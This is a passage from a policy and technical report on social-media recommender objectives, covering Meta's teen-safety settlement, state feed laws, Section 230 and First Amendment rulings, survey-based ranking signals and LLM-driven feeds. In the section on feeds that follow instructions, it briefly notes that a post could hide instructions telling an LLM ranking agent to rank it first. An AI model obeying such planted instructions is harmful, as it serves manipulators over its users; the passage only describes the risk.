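| Pauses after 15 minutes without a break, and at 60 and 90 minutes in total | Yes | No |
| No like counts | Yes | No |
| Autoplay off | No | No |
| Feed without personalisation | No | Yes |

Meta must show teenagers prompts with clear options to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, says parents can make either choice the default for their child. But the ordinary feed stays personalised unless the teenager or a parent changes it, and none of these terms changes what the feed maximises. The sixteen-year-old who watches dieting videos for 20 seconds each could still see 360 of them in two hours, unless Meta's content controls filtered them out.

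Options of this kind have a poor record. At the trial, the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged users to close the app. He had praised it in public, but very few teenagers used it (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*).

The time limit may indirectly affect what the recommender optimises for. A teenager who used to spend three hours a day on Instagram now stops at two, unless a parent lifts the limit, so Meta gains nothing from making the feed more gripping for that person. Meta can still gain by increasing the use of anyone who spends less than two hours a day, for example from forty minutes to two hours.

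Parts of the settlement also depend on what Meta's rivals do. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the overnight block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. News From The States reports that Meta pays only about 70% of the money unless TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable measures. Meta's agreement to pay more if its rivals adopt such measures suggests that it expects to lose users to them through careful design mainly when it acts alone.

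EPIC considers the terms an improvement but says that most of them repeat what a growing number of states already require, and that many overlap with features Meta already claimed to offer. The terms are still better than a voluntary promise because they are enforceable, and an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years.

### Which feeds California and New York restrict

California and New York have gone further than the settlement by requiring a parent's permission before a minor can get a personalised feed. California's law is the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, or SB 976. New York's is the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, which the state passed in 2024. Both restrict what they call an "addictive feed", which they define in similar terms as a feed that selects or orders other users' posts based on information about the viewer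 or the viewer's device.

Under exceptions in the definitions, a platform may show minors posts from accounts they follow, results for their searches, and private messages, as long as it doesn't use other information about them to choose or rank what it shows. The laws cover only media that users make or share, so they don't restrict Netflix's recommendations from its own catalogue.

Despite the name, the definitions depend on what data the feed uses, not on what it maximises, and they don't mention addiction or engagement. This has some odd results.

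| Feed for a sixteen-year-old | Needs a parent's consent? |
|---|---|
| Videos chosen from her history to maximise viewing time | Yes |
| Videos chosen from her history because she will probably be glad next week that she saw them | Yes |
| Posts from accounts she follows, ordered by predicted viewing time | Yes |
| Posts from accounts she follows, newest first | No |
| The country's most gripping videos, in the same order for everyone | No |

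A feed designed to serve teenagers' long-term interests would need the same consent as one designed to keep them up all night, if both used the teenagers' past behaviour. This rule is much easier to enforce than one about objectives, because an inspector can more easily find out which data a ranking uses than what it is designed to achieve. But it gives companies no reason to improve the personalised feed.

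In California, parents can consent to the personalised feed, which is then limited to one hour a day unless they change the limit. The app must open on a feed without personalisation unless they choose otherwise. They can also allow notifications at night and during school hours, which the law otherwise bars. In New York, parents can consent to the personalised feed and to notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. Once a parent has agreed, neither law limits what the feed optimises for.

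Until 2027, California's restriction applies only where a company knows that a user is a minor. From then on, companies must take steps to work out users' ages. New York's prohibitions take effect 180 days after the attorney general completes the accompanying rules. Neither law protects adults like Maya, though she may have to prove her age to keep her current feed.

### Section 230 and the platform's own recommendations

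Under Section 230, no platform may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a false rumour about a restaurant, the owner can sue the user but generally not the platform. Without this protection, a platform might have to check every post before publishing it, or refuse to carry anything risky.

People who sue over addictive design argue that they are holding the platform responsible for its own work. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts accepted this argument in the state's case against Meta, ruling that Section 230 does not automatically shield companies from claims about how they design and run their products. But the effect of a design feature can depend on the content it delivers. Infinite scroll keeps people awake only if the feed interests them, whereas a notification at 3 a.m. can wake a child whatever it links to.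 Section 230 is therefore much less likely to block claims about notifications than claims about ranking, which only determines which posts people see.

A federal appeals court took on ranking itself in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after trying a "blackout challenge" that she had seen in a video on TikTok's "For You" feed. The Third Circuit, which sits in Philadelphia, let her mother's claim go ahead. It reasoned roughly as follows:

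1. Section 230 protects a platform only from liability for information that somebody else provided.
2. When a platform selects and arranges other people's posts, the result is the platform's own expression.
3. TikTok's algorithm selected the video for Nylah, who had not searched for it.
4. Therefore, the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 does not protect it.

Other appeals courts have disagreed. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that Section 230 still applied when Facebook's algorithms recommended content. The best argument for that view is that choosing what to print is part of publishing. A newspaper editor expresses a judgement by running a reader's letter, but the letter is still the reader's. If Section 230 stops courts from treating platforms as publishers of other people's posts, it would be strange for a platform to lose that protection by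 making the choices publishers ordinarily make. The Third Circuit's view is that the law covers hosting the video but not recommending it to a ten-year-old, which is a separate act.

### Whether a personalised feed is speech

The Third Circuit based the second step of its reasoning on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts for more analysis, but the majority explained that a platform, like a newspaper, makes expressive choices when it uses its own standards to decide which posts to show. The First Amendment protects those choices, even though other people wrote the posts.

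The majority in *Moody* expressly left open the case of algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, wrote separately that an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like might deserve different treatment. This leaves a gap in the Third Circuit's argument in *Anderson*, which relied on *Moody* for a kind of feed that *Moody* may not cover.

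The question came up again when the trade group NetChoice challenged SB 976. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2025 that the companies themselves would have to take part, because their feeds differ. Meta filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that November, and TikTok and Google also challenged the law. On 5 August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, refused to block the restrictions on feeds while the cases continue, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win.

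*A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Judge Davila's reasoning. Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive. A company that bars posts encouraging self-harm is making a value judgement, and he wrote that such decisions have a "moral valence". He thought personalisation has none. A platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts that this person will watch them, not because the company wants to express a view about cats. He therefore called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

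Davila is right about the cats. A model's estimate that a user has a 10% chance of liking a post doesn't reflect its engineers' opinion of the post. But few real feeds respond solely to how users act, because the prediction is only one part of the score. The rest includes the company's own value judgements, such as X's decision to cut scores by a quarter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

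Still, a value judgement isn't always a message. A supermarket that puts sweets by the till has judged that sales matter more than its customers' health, but hardly anyone would call the display speech. A user who sees a post in third place can't tell that its author lost a quarter of the score, let alone what X meant by that. The companies' claim seems strongest for weights that express a view about content, such as a penalty for sensational health advice, and weakest for weights that only help to predict how long someone will stay.

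Comparing the feed to a mirror is also too generous. If people often engage with things they don't value, a feed that maximises engagement reflects their impulses better than their interests. That is a reason to regulate the feed, and it doesn't make the feed any more like speech.

Under the rulings of Davila and the Third Circuit, an argument that helps a platform with one defence can hurt it with the other.

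| If a court decides that a personalised feed is | The First Amendment | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own speech | Protects the feed against many laws | May not protect the platform from lawsuits over what it recommends |
| Not the platform's speech | Gives the platform much less protection | Is more likely to cover recommendations of other people's posts |

Platforms would like their feeds to count as their own expression under the First Amendment and as other people's content under Section 230. These positions are consistent if a platform is like a newspaper editor, who expresses a judgement by choosing to print somebody else's letter. But a platform that describes its feed as its own voice when challenging California's SB 976 should expect a bereaved parent who sues it to cite that description.

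### Teenagers' own right to a recommended feed

Even if the feed isn't the platform's speech, it carries the speech of the people who post, and teenagers may have a right to receive it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation make this argument in a brief to the Ninth Circuit. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) explains that SB 976 requires teenagers to get their parents' permission before they can see recommended posts from other users. The mirror ruling doesn't settle whether teenagers have this right, because it concerns only what the companies express.

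The Supreme Court has sympathised with similar arguments. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and doubted that a state may stop children from hearing something merely because their parents haven't consented.

California can reply that SB 976 doesn't hide any posts, and that teenagers can still search for anything and follow anyone. That is probably enough for most teenagers, but it helps less when someone doesn't know what to search for. The journalist who realised that she was bisexual because of what Netflix recommended would not have searched for the answer. A gay teenager with hostile parents could be in the same position on TikTok, and would be very unlikely to ask those parents to approve a personalised feed. Letting older teenagers consent for themselves would give up some protection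 but would answer much of this objection.

MediaPost's *California Battles Google, Meta Over Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports that, as of 9 September, California was urging the appeals court to reject the companies' latest attempt to block enforcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation filed its brief about a week later. The companies are appealing against Davila's refusal to temporarily block the law, so even a ruling for California would not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

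### Whether a law could require a welfare objective

Even if the Ninth Circuit agrees with Davila, his reasoning would not do much to support a law requiring platforms to optimise for welfare. He let California restrict personalised feeds because predicting what people will watch involves no judgement about what is worth watching. Ranking by welfare usually does involve such a judgement, so under his distinction it looks more like speech, and a law requiring it could force companies to express the government's view.

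How strictly a court would review such a law depends largely on how closely the law is tied to the content of posts. If a law regulates speech because of its content, the government normally has to show that the law serves a compelling aim and that nothing less restrictive would achieve it. Few laws pass this test, but an easier one applies to laws that burden speech regardless of its content.

| What the law requires | Whose judgement ranks the posts | Chance of surviving |
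|---|---|---|
| Ask users which posts they value, and give their answers a minimum weight | The user's | Fair |
| Improve users' average mood | The state's, about how posts should affect people | Poor |
| Show fewer hostile political posts | The state's, about what posts should say | Very poor |

A law requiring platforms to ask users what they want has the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, because the state would not have to judge any post. The feed would still reflect its users, but it would draw on what they say they want as well as what they do. A platform could object that the law was rewriting its ranking formula. That objection would be serious if the formula is speech, but much weaker if Davila is right that it isn't.

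A platform whose users feel worse after reading about a war could meet a mood target by hiding news about it, even though the target doesn't mention any subject. The Supreme Court held in *Boos v. Barry* (1988) that a law aimed at the emotional effect of speech on its audience is a law about content, so a mood target would probably face the stricter test. The state would then have to explain why it hadn't first tried something milder, such as limits on notifications.

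A rule against hostile posts would have to cover a furious post about a corrupt mayor, and officials could use it to protect the mayor. The majority in *Moody* rejected the idea that a government may adjust the mix of speech on a private platform to get a balance it prefers. Social goals, however good, are therefore the hardest part of a recommender system's objective for an American legislature to impose.

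This helps to explain why American remedies, such as time limits, pauses and overnight bans on notifications, apply to every post alike and rarely govern which posts a feed shows. A duty of loyalty to users, if a legislature wrote one, might also fare better in court than a content rule, since states already regulate what lawyers may say to their clients.

Companies can agree to terms that a state could not impose. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the part of SB 976 that hid like counts from minors by default, because it probably violated the First Amendment. A year later Meta accepted a ban on like counts for minors in its settlement. Attorneys general could also negotiate over ranking, for instance by asking a company to give survey answers a minimum weight and to let the auditor check that it does.

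The First Amendment does not stop a company from voluntarily adopting a welfare objective. A company that did so would have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than one that maximised viewing time, because it could point to a published standard and say that its ranking expresses its view of what is worth people's attention. If other courts follow *Anderson*, though, the same statement would make it easier to hold the company responsible when it recommends something dangerous.

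## Choosing signals of what users value

A company that wants to rank posts by what its users value needs numbers for its scoring formula. It can't record value directly, so it has to rely on signals that it can record or predict, which are only proxies for value.

Moehring and colleagues propose long-term user value as a target, defined as outcomes that fit people's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". Under this definition, Maya's wish to be asleep by midnight counts for more than her wish for another clip. The definition favours reflective preferences, so the doubts about whether those are always right apply to it too. It also covers only users, which leaves out the restaurant owner.

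The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) ranks the kinds of evidence a platform can use to judge what users value. Preferences that people set themselves come first, followed by the accounts they choose to follow, survey answers, and predictions of how people who weren't surveyed would have answered. Behaviour alone doesn't qualify, so a platform that predicts value from clicks has to show that its predictions match what users, or a representative sample of them, say they want.

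Much of what outsiders know about how these signals perform comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). For the paper, 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, met for a day and recorded what they could agree on. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more than a chronological feed, and that adding other signals can bring them back even more. Some of this evidence comes from private experiments that outsiders cannot check.

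### Settings and "not interested" buttons

Some settings work as simple rules. If a user blocks a topic, the system removes matching posts before it ranks anything. A tap on "not interested" can also become training data. Systems such as X's learn to predict who else would tap the button on a post, and lower the post's score accordingly.

Negative feedback is rare but informative. An internal Facebook analysis from 2022, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When Facebook trained a model on signals such as taps on the small X in the corner of each post, and used its predictions in ranking, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less common.

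Few people use the controls that platforms give them, apart from the follow button, but one platform increased the number who did up to tenfold by making its controls more prominent. Defaults matter even more. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. A setting that someone has never changed is therefore very weak evidence of what they want.

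A tap can also be ambiguous. The sixteen-year-old who taps "not interested" on a dieting video may be tired of dieting videos, of that creator or of a video she has already seen. If she is tired of dieting videos but the system filters out only the creator, she will get dieting videos from other people and conclude that the button is broken.

### Asking about a single video

A platform can instead ask people about an item they have just seen. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys for ranking. Platforms choose at random whom to ask, so the answers don't come mainly from the small group of people who click the most.

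Few people answer satisfaction surveys. The Chinese video company Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" after about 0.5% of views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of those requests (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it gets no answers from people who swipe away at once.

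The wording of survey questions matters a great deal. Workshop participants had often found that users answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. They also struggled to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

*Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared how much three questions each helped to predict whether a user would come back the next day. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers.

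| Question asked after a video | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|
| None (the prediction uses behaviour and other data) | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning made a clear difference. The researchers take this as a point in its favour, which it is for a company that wants return visits. But a video on how to fix a dripping tap can be well worth someone's time and give them no reason to come back tomorrow. A company that picks its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits is choosing a better measure of future engagement, which may or may not be a better measure of value.

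### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

Since hardly anyone answers, the platform has to predict what everyone else would have said. Bakhshi and colleagues, and Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), describe much the same procedure:

1. The platform asks its question after a random sample of videos.
2. Engineers turn each answer into a yes or a no. Bakhshi and colleagues count the top two options as yes and the bottom two as no. They drop the neutral answers, which made their model less accurate.
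3. They give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. If 4% of older users answer but only 2% of younger ones do, each younger person's answer counts double.
4. For each answer, they look up what the system had already predicted about that user and that video, such as the chance of a like or a comment.
5. They fit a formula that turns those predictions into the probability of a yes.
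6. The platform applies the formula to every user and every video.

The two posts from the start of the report show how this works. Post A had a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment and a 0.1% chance of a hide, while post B had 5%, 5% and 0.3%. Suppose the survey answers produce this formula:

z = −0.4 + 10 × P(like) − 5 × P(comment) − 80 × P(hide)

probability of "worth my time" = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

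Post A gets z = 0.42, which gives a probability of 0.6. Post B gets z = −0.39, which gives 0.4.

In the original ranking formula, engineers had decided that a hide should offset 50 likes and that comments were a good sign. In this made-up case, users' answers imply that a hide offsets eight likes and that comments are a slightly bad sign. A few thousand answers in effect let users correct the engineers' weights, which nobody could have done from the logs alone.

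The engineers still have to decide how much the new prediction counts. If they add it to the old scores of 0.25 and 0.40 with a weight of w, then

score of A = 0.25 + 0.6w

score of B = 0.40 + 0.4w

| Weight on the survey prediction (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | A |

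Post A overtakes post B once w passes 0.75. Bakhshi and colleagues use a more cautious system that gives a fixed boost to videos with a predicted probability above 0.76, marks down those below 0.38, and leaves the rest alone. Posts A and B would both fall in the middle range, so B would still rank higher.

Kuaishou trains one large model on answers and behaviour together. If every record had the same influence, the behaviour would outweigh the answers by 10,000 to one, so Li and colleagues give the answers their own small set of parameters, which behavioural data cannot change. A separate part of the training pushes the main model to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying.

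These predictions are not very accurate. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow bell curves, a model with that correlation picks the better of two videos about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a feed chooses from far more than two videos. If it shows the 1% of candidates with the highest predicted answers, their average actual rating should be about half a standard deviation above that of a random selection. So a weak prediction can still improve a feed considerably, at least until creators learn to exploit it.

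The published tests are encouraging. When Meta tested its model on more than 10 million Facebook users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. In Kuaishou's seven-day test, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part of the app and 0.5% in another. In a 14-day test by Bakhshi and colleagues, taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%.

Engagement went up in all three tests, by 5.2% in Meta's. Li and colleagues consider the extra time on Kuaishou a sign of "sustained user value", but a feed that was harder to stop watching would also produce a week of longer sessions. The survey results are better evidence that users gained something. But the surveys asked about single videos, and Maya would probably say that each of her comedy clips was worth her time.

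### Asking about the whole experience

Some harms only show up over an evening or a week, so platforms also ask users about longer periods. YouTube has asked users whether their homepage had too many clickbait videos that day. Meta has regularly asked users whether they had encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days.

These answers can't go directly into the formula. If Maya sees 200 clips and rates her evening 2 out of 5, her rating doesn't show which clips were responsible. Managers can use the answers to compare two versions of a feed or choose between sets of weights, but answers to broader questions change less. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift measures such as general well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 move to "meaningful social interactions", it found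 no difference in well-being between those with the new feed and those who had kept the old one for six months.

One platform concluded that "a narrow scope works". For example, a platform can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers and see the change in what teenagers report. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, although general well-being stayed the same.

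As in the trials of quitting Facebook, these small averages can hide larger effects on a few people, such as those with eating disorders who keep getting dieting videos. The experiments also miss the effects of creators responding to the ranking, because those effects reach both the treatment and control groups.

### Quality ratings and slower actions

A quality rating is a score for an item that is the same for every user. Paid raters may assign it, as they do for Google Search, or a model may be trained to imitate them. Some platforms use rules of thumb instead. The rating is then added to the sum with its own weight. Many people at the workshop had found that items with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially posts about politics and health.

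The best public evidence that a signal can lower engagement at first and raise it later comes from quality ratings. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was growing. Facebook removed many of its quality terms, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. A month later these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A team that judged either change after a few weeks would have made the wrong decision, even if it cared only about engagement.

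The weakness of quality ratings is that they come from someone other than the user. Most people resent clickbait once they have clicked on it, so penalising it hardly goes against their wishes. But a fan of celebrity gossip who is shown less of it because a rater thinks it trashy can fairly complain of paternalism.

A platform can also give more weight to actions that take time, effort or intention, without having to ask users anything. Bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a long comment tends to predict return visits better than a quick tap does. In 2012 YouTube began to rank by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but more people came back in the long term.

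But effort doesn't always show approval. Moehring and colleagues point out that people may write long comments in a rage, or follow an account to keep an eye on someone they dislike. They class long-term retention as a clear signal, but this seems too generous, because the students who wished TikTok didn't exist had kept using it. Watch time has fared worst, since it was an improvement on clicks in 2012 but in 2026 the European Commission wants TikTok to stop using it to choose videos.

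### Letting one trusted signal interpret the rest

Replies are ambiguous and clicks even more so, so a designer needs a way to decide how much weight to give each. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) propose starting from one signal whose meaning is fairly certain, called an anchor, and using it to interpret the others. They tried this on Twitter's notifications with data from millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, on the assumption that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

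A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value, and never on the ones they do. Then for any group of notifications,

share not valued = share that get a press / 0.02

Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications that have no value to them, and never on the others. If they press it on 1% of all notifications, then half of all notifications have no value to the people who receive them. If they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then 10% of those have no value. Presses are rare, but comparing their rates after different actions makes it possible to estimate the value of notifications on which nobody pressed the button.

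People often have to open a notification before they know that they dislike it. Suppose they press the button on 4% of the unvalued notifications they have opened, and that 1.2% of all opened notifications get a press. Then 1.2/4 = 30% of the opened notifications had no value. A designer who still divided by 2% would get 60% and wrongly conclude that opening a notification is a bad sign. Similarly, in a version of Twitter's model that ignored the link between opening a notification and pressing the button, a click lowered the probability of value from its starting point of 50% to 32%. Once the researchers allowed for this link, a click raised the probability to 65%.

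| What the user does | Probability that the user values the notification |
|---|---|
| Turns notifications off | 0% |
| Clicks on it in the app | 65% |
| Opens it from the phone's home screen | 69% |
| Watches the video | 77% |
| Lingers for more than 6 seconds | 80% |
| Follows the link | 84% |
| Replies | 93% |
| Lingers for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

The method can also handle combinations, which a simple weighted sum can't. A long session gives a probability of 91% when it follows someone opening a notification from the home screen, but only 64% when it follows a click inside the app, because that person was using Twitter anyway.

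The percentages depend on some bold assumptions. To work out how people behave when they don't value a notification, Milli and colleagues used notifications that Twitter had sent at random and assumed that users valued none of them. They checked that the results were sensible, for instance that a retweet counts for more than a click, but did not compare them with users' survey answers, a comparison they recommend as a further test.

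The figure for replies depends heavily on the anchor. With this anchor, value means roughly "what people don't ask to see less of". Someone who enjoys arguing with strangers won't ask to see fewer arguments, so angry replies will look like value. Maya would never press "See less often" on a comedy clip either. A designer who wants value to mean more than that needs a better anchor. Likes aren't suitable because, as the researchers note, people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

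### Feeds that follow instructions

Language models have made it possible to let people say what they want in a sentence. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents...*, make a moral case for building recommender systems this way:

1. A feed should give people what they would choose with good information, enough options and enough self-control.
2. Behaviour is poor evidence of this, and systems that learn from it need to track people constantly, which favours the largest platforms.
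3. A language model can read a post and compare it with goals that the user has put into words, so it needs neither the tracking nor the large platform.
4. People can also read those goals, correct them and ask why a post appeared, which gives them more control over their own attention.
5. Therefore, researchers who want to improve public communication should work on such systems.

The third step works only if the agent can reach the posts. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, concedes that the major platforms would undoubtedly restrict such agents from browsing their sites, but is more hopeful about open networks such as Mastodon. People could also manipulate the agents in a new way, by hiding instructions in a post that tell the model to rank it first. Lazar and colleagues accept that no current system is immune, but doubt that this would be clearly worse than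 the manipulation people face now.

Running a large model on thousands of posts every time somebody opens an app would also take too much computation. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the large model only in training. The model judges whether a user who made a given request would approve of a given item, and smaller, faster models learn to imitate its judgements. The recommender then adds their prediction to the weighted sum. In a study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd felt more in control and more satisfied, and engaged no less.

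Lazar and colleagues find it hardest to answer the objection that people may not want to do the work, and admit that it has "no easy solution". *Bonsai* (2025) is a tool that turns written goals into a feed for the social network Bluesky. *PILOT* (Feng et al., 2025) reports that people who built their own feeds with it liked its transparency but found it more effort than using a familiar feed.

People also struggle to describe what they want, a problem that Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the articulation gap in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not think to mention how much sarcasm they can stand. The researchers asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed, then randomly assigned them to one of two ways of improving the description. A language model interviewed one group about the feed's purpose, the topics it should cover and what makes a post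 good or bad. The other group got similar guidance but revised their descriptions alone.

Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced to the one from their first attempt, 29% preferred the first attempt and 23% had no preference. Opinion in the other group was split almost evenly, so the questions seem to have helped, not just the extra time. The interview didn't make people significantly more frustrated. But these people had agreed to take part in a study, and it is much less certain that someone who never opens the settings page would sit through an interview. *Paper Skygest* (2026) also warns that trials of custom feeds on Bluesky involve users who may be unlike other people.

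Meta has brought a simpler version to a mass audience. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes how people can ask to see more or less of a topic for a while, for example to avoid a TV show they haven't caught up on. They can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* reports that if someone engages a lot with the posts that follow a request, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them. A temporary request can therefore have a lasting effect through engagement, the signal that written requests were supposed to correct.

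A written request can also be impulsive. On Sunday afternoon Maya might write "nothing gripping after eleven", and at half past midnight she might write "more like that last one". A system that always follows the latest instruction would serve her impulses. It needs to know which of her instructions she wants to take priority, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her when she is less likely to be acting on impulse, such as on Sunday afternoon.

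### Whether anyone can measure welfare

A sceptic could say that none of these signals can measure how well a person's life is going, because nobody can measure that. On this view, a company that claims to optimise for welfare is really optimising for answers to the questions its survey team wrote, whereas a click at least records something the user did.

Bias in who responds is a bigger problem than low response rates. At Kuaishou's rates, a platform with ten billion views a day could still collect up to a million answers daily. Engineers can correct for age, country and how much people use the app, because they have records of these, but not for patience or mood. If contented people are more likely to answer than irritated ones, the results will overstate satisfaction, and engineers won't be able to tell from the data.

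People may also flatter themselves in surveys, for example by rating a documentary highly because they would like to be someone who enjoys documentaries. This changes the order of posts only if it raises some ratings more than others. A feed based only on surveys might then fill up with worthy videos that people skip. This is a good reason to keep some engagement in the formula, since its bias towards tempting posts could offset the surveys' probable bias towards worthy ones.

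Random surveys are hard for outsiders to rig. Activists can agree to report an opponent's posts, which is why some platforms limit how much such reports count, but they can't arrange to be surveyed. Creators can still influence the predicted survey answers, which depend partly on likes and comments, so a creator who begs for likes may raise the prediction without making a better video. New survey answers would gradually correct for this, provided the company keeps collecting them and refitting the formula.

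The company has the most scope to game a survey, because it chooses the question. Cunningham and colleagues note that a team can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former employees have said that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. That may have been a worthy aim, but a company could equally choose a question whose answers track viewing time. It therefore makes sense for outsiders to survey users too. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests external surveys of how many people regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it.

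No survey measures the whole of a user's welfare, but a company can tell that one feed is better for people than another without a full measure, just as a doctor can tell that a patient is recovering without a theory of health. A click doesn't show that the user benefited from it. Leaving welfare out of the formula doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives every signal of welfare a weight of zero.

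The timing of the question may matter as much as the wording. At half past midnight, Maya would sincerely say that the clip was worth her time. Some platforms already ask people about their last session when they next open the app, which for Maya would be the following morning.

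## Adding social goals to the ranking

Suppose a platform's surveys worked perfectly, so that all users saw only posts they would still be glad to have seen the next morning. The false rumour about the restaurant could still spread, and users could still end up further apart than any of them would have chosen.

### How pleasing each user can divide them all

Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, model how this could happen. Each user and creator has an opinion between −1 and 1 on every topic. A user's opinion moves towards those of their friends and the creator they have just watched, but their original opinion limits how far it moves. Creators drift towards the opinions of their audience. Users are more satisfied the closer a creator's opinion is to their own, so a recommender that tries to satisfy each user picks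 the closest creator.

A simple example has two users, Ana at 0.1 and Ben at −0.1, and two creators at 0.8 and −0.8 who never change their minds. The recommender shows Ana the first creator and Ben the second. If each viewing closes a tenth of the remaining distance between viewer and creator, then after ten viewings Ana is at 0.56 and Ben is at −0.56. Both are more satisfied, since each is now 0.24 away from the creator they watch instead of 0.7. But the distance between Ana and Ben has grown from 0.2 to 1.1.

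Schüepp and colleagues prove that if users have no friends and creators never change their opinions, each user stays with one creator and gets steadily closer to that creator's opinion. Friends weaken this effect, because in the model a user who listens more to friends listens less to recommendations.

The proposed remedy imitates the influence of friends and has one setting, d. The recommender averages the opinions of the user and everyone who influences them within d steps (a friend is one step away, a friend's friend two), then picks creators close to that average. Suppose a user at 0.6 has friends at 0.2 and −0.2, and the creators are at 0.7 and 0.1. With d = 0, the recommender uses only the user's opinion and picks the creator at 0.7. With d = 1, the average is 0.2, so it picks the creator at 0.1. The user is less satisfied because the content is now 0.5 away from their own opinion instead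 of 0.1.

In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, clustering and satisfaction both fell as d rose. The best compromise was d = 3, where clustering had dropped sharply and satisfaction was still high. A real platform couldn't simply copy that number. Users in the simulation had about 11 connections each, so three steps might reach most of the 600 but would reach only a tiny part of a platform with a billion users.

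The model assumes that people like what they agree with and come to agree with what they see. The second assumption is doubtful. A large experiment on Facebook during the 2020 election found no evidence that seeing like-minded sources affected polarisation, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Experiments that showed people more content from the other side have had mixed results, with hostility falling in one and rising in another. So the model shows that satisfying users one at a time can divide them, but it is weak evidence that this is happening, or that showing them more varied opinions would help.

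Ranking for each user separately can also disadvantage people who post. If one author's posts score 0.50 for every user and another's score 0.49, the first author ranks higher in every feed, though no user would much mind seeing the second instead. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that better predictions can't fix this, because the problem comes from how a ranked list distributes attention.

### What people who usually disagree both approve of

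Showing people their opponents' posts may fail because they will find many of those posts unpleasant. Bridging-based ranking instead favours items approved by people who usually disagree with each other. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Users write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. Notes that score well enough appear under the post.

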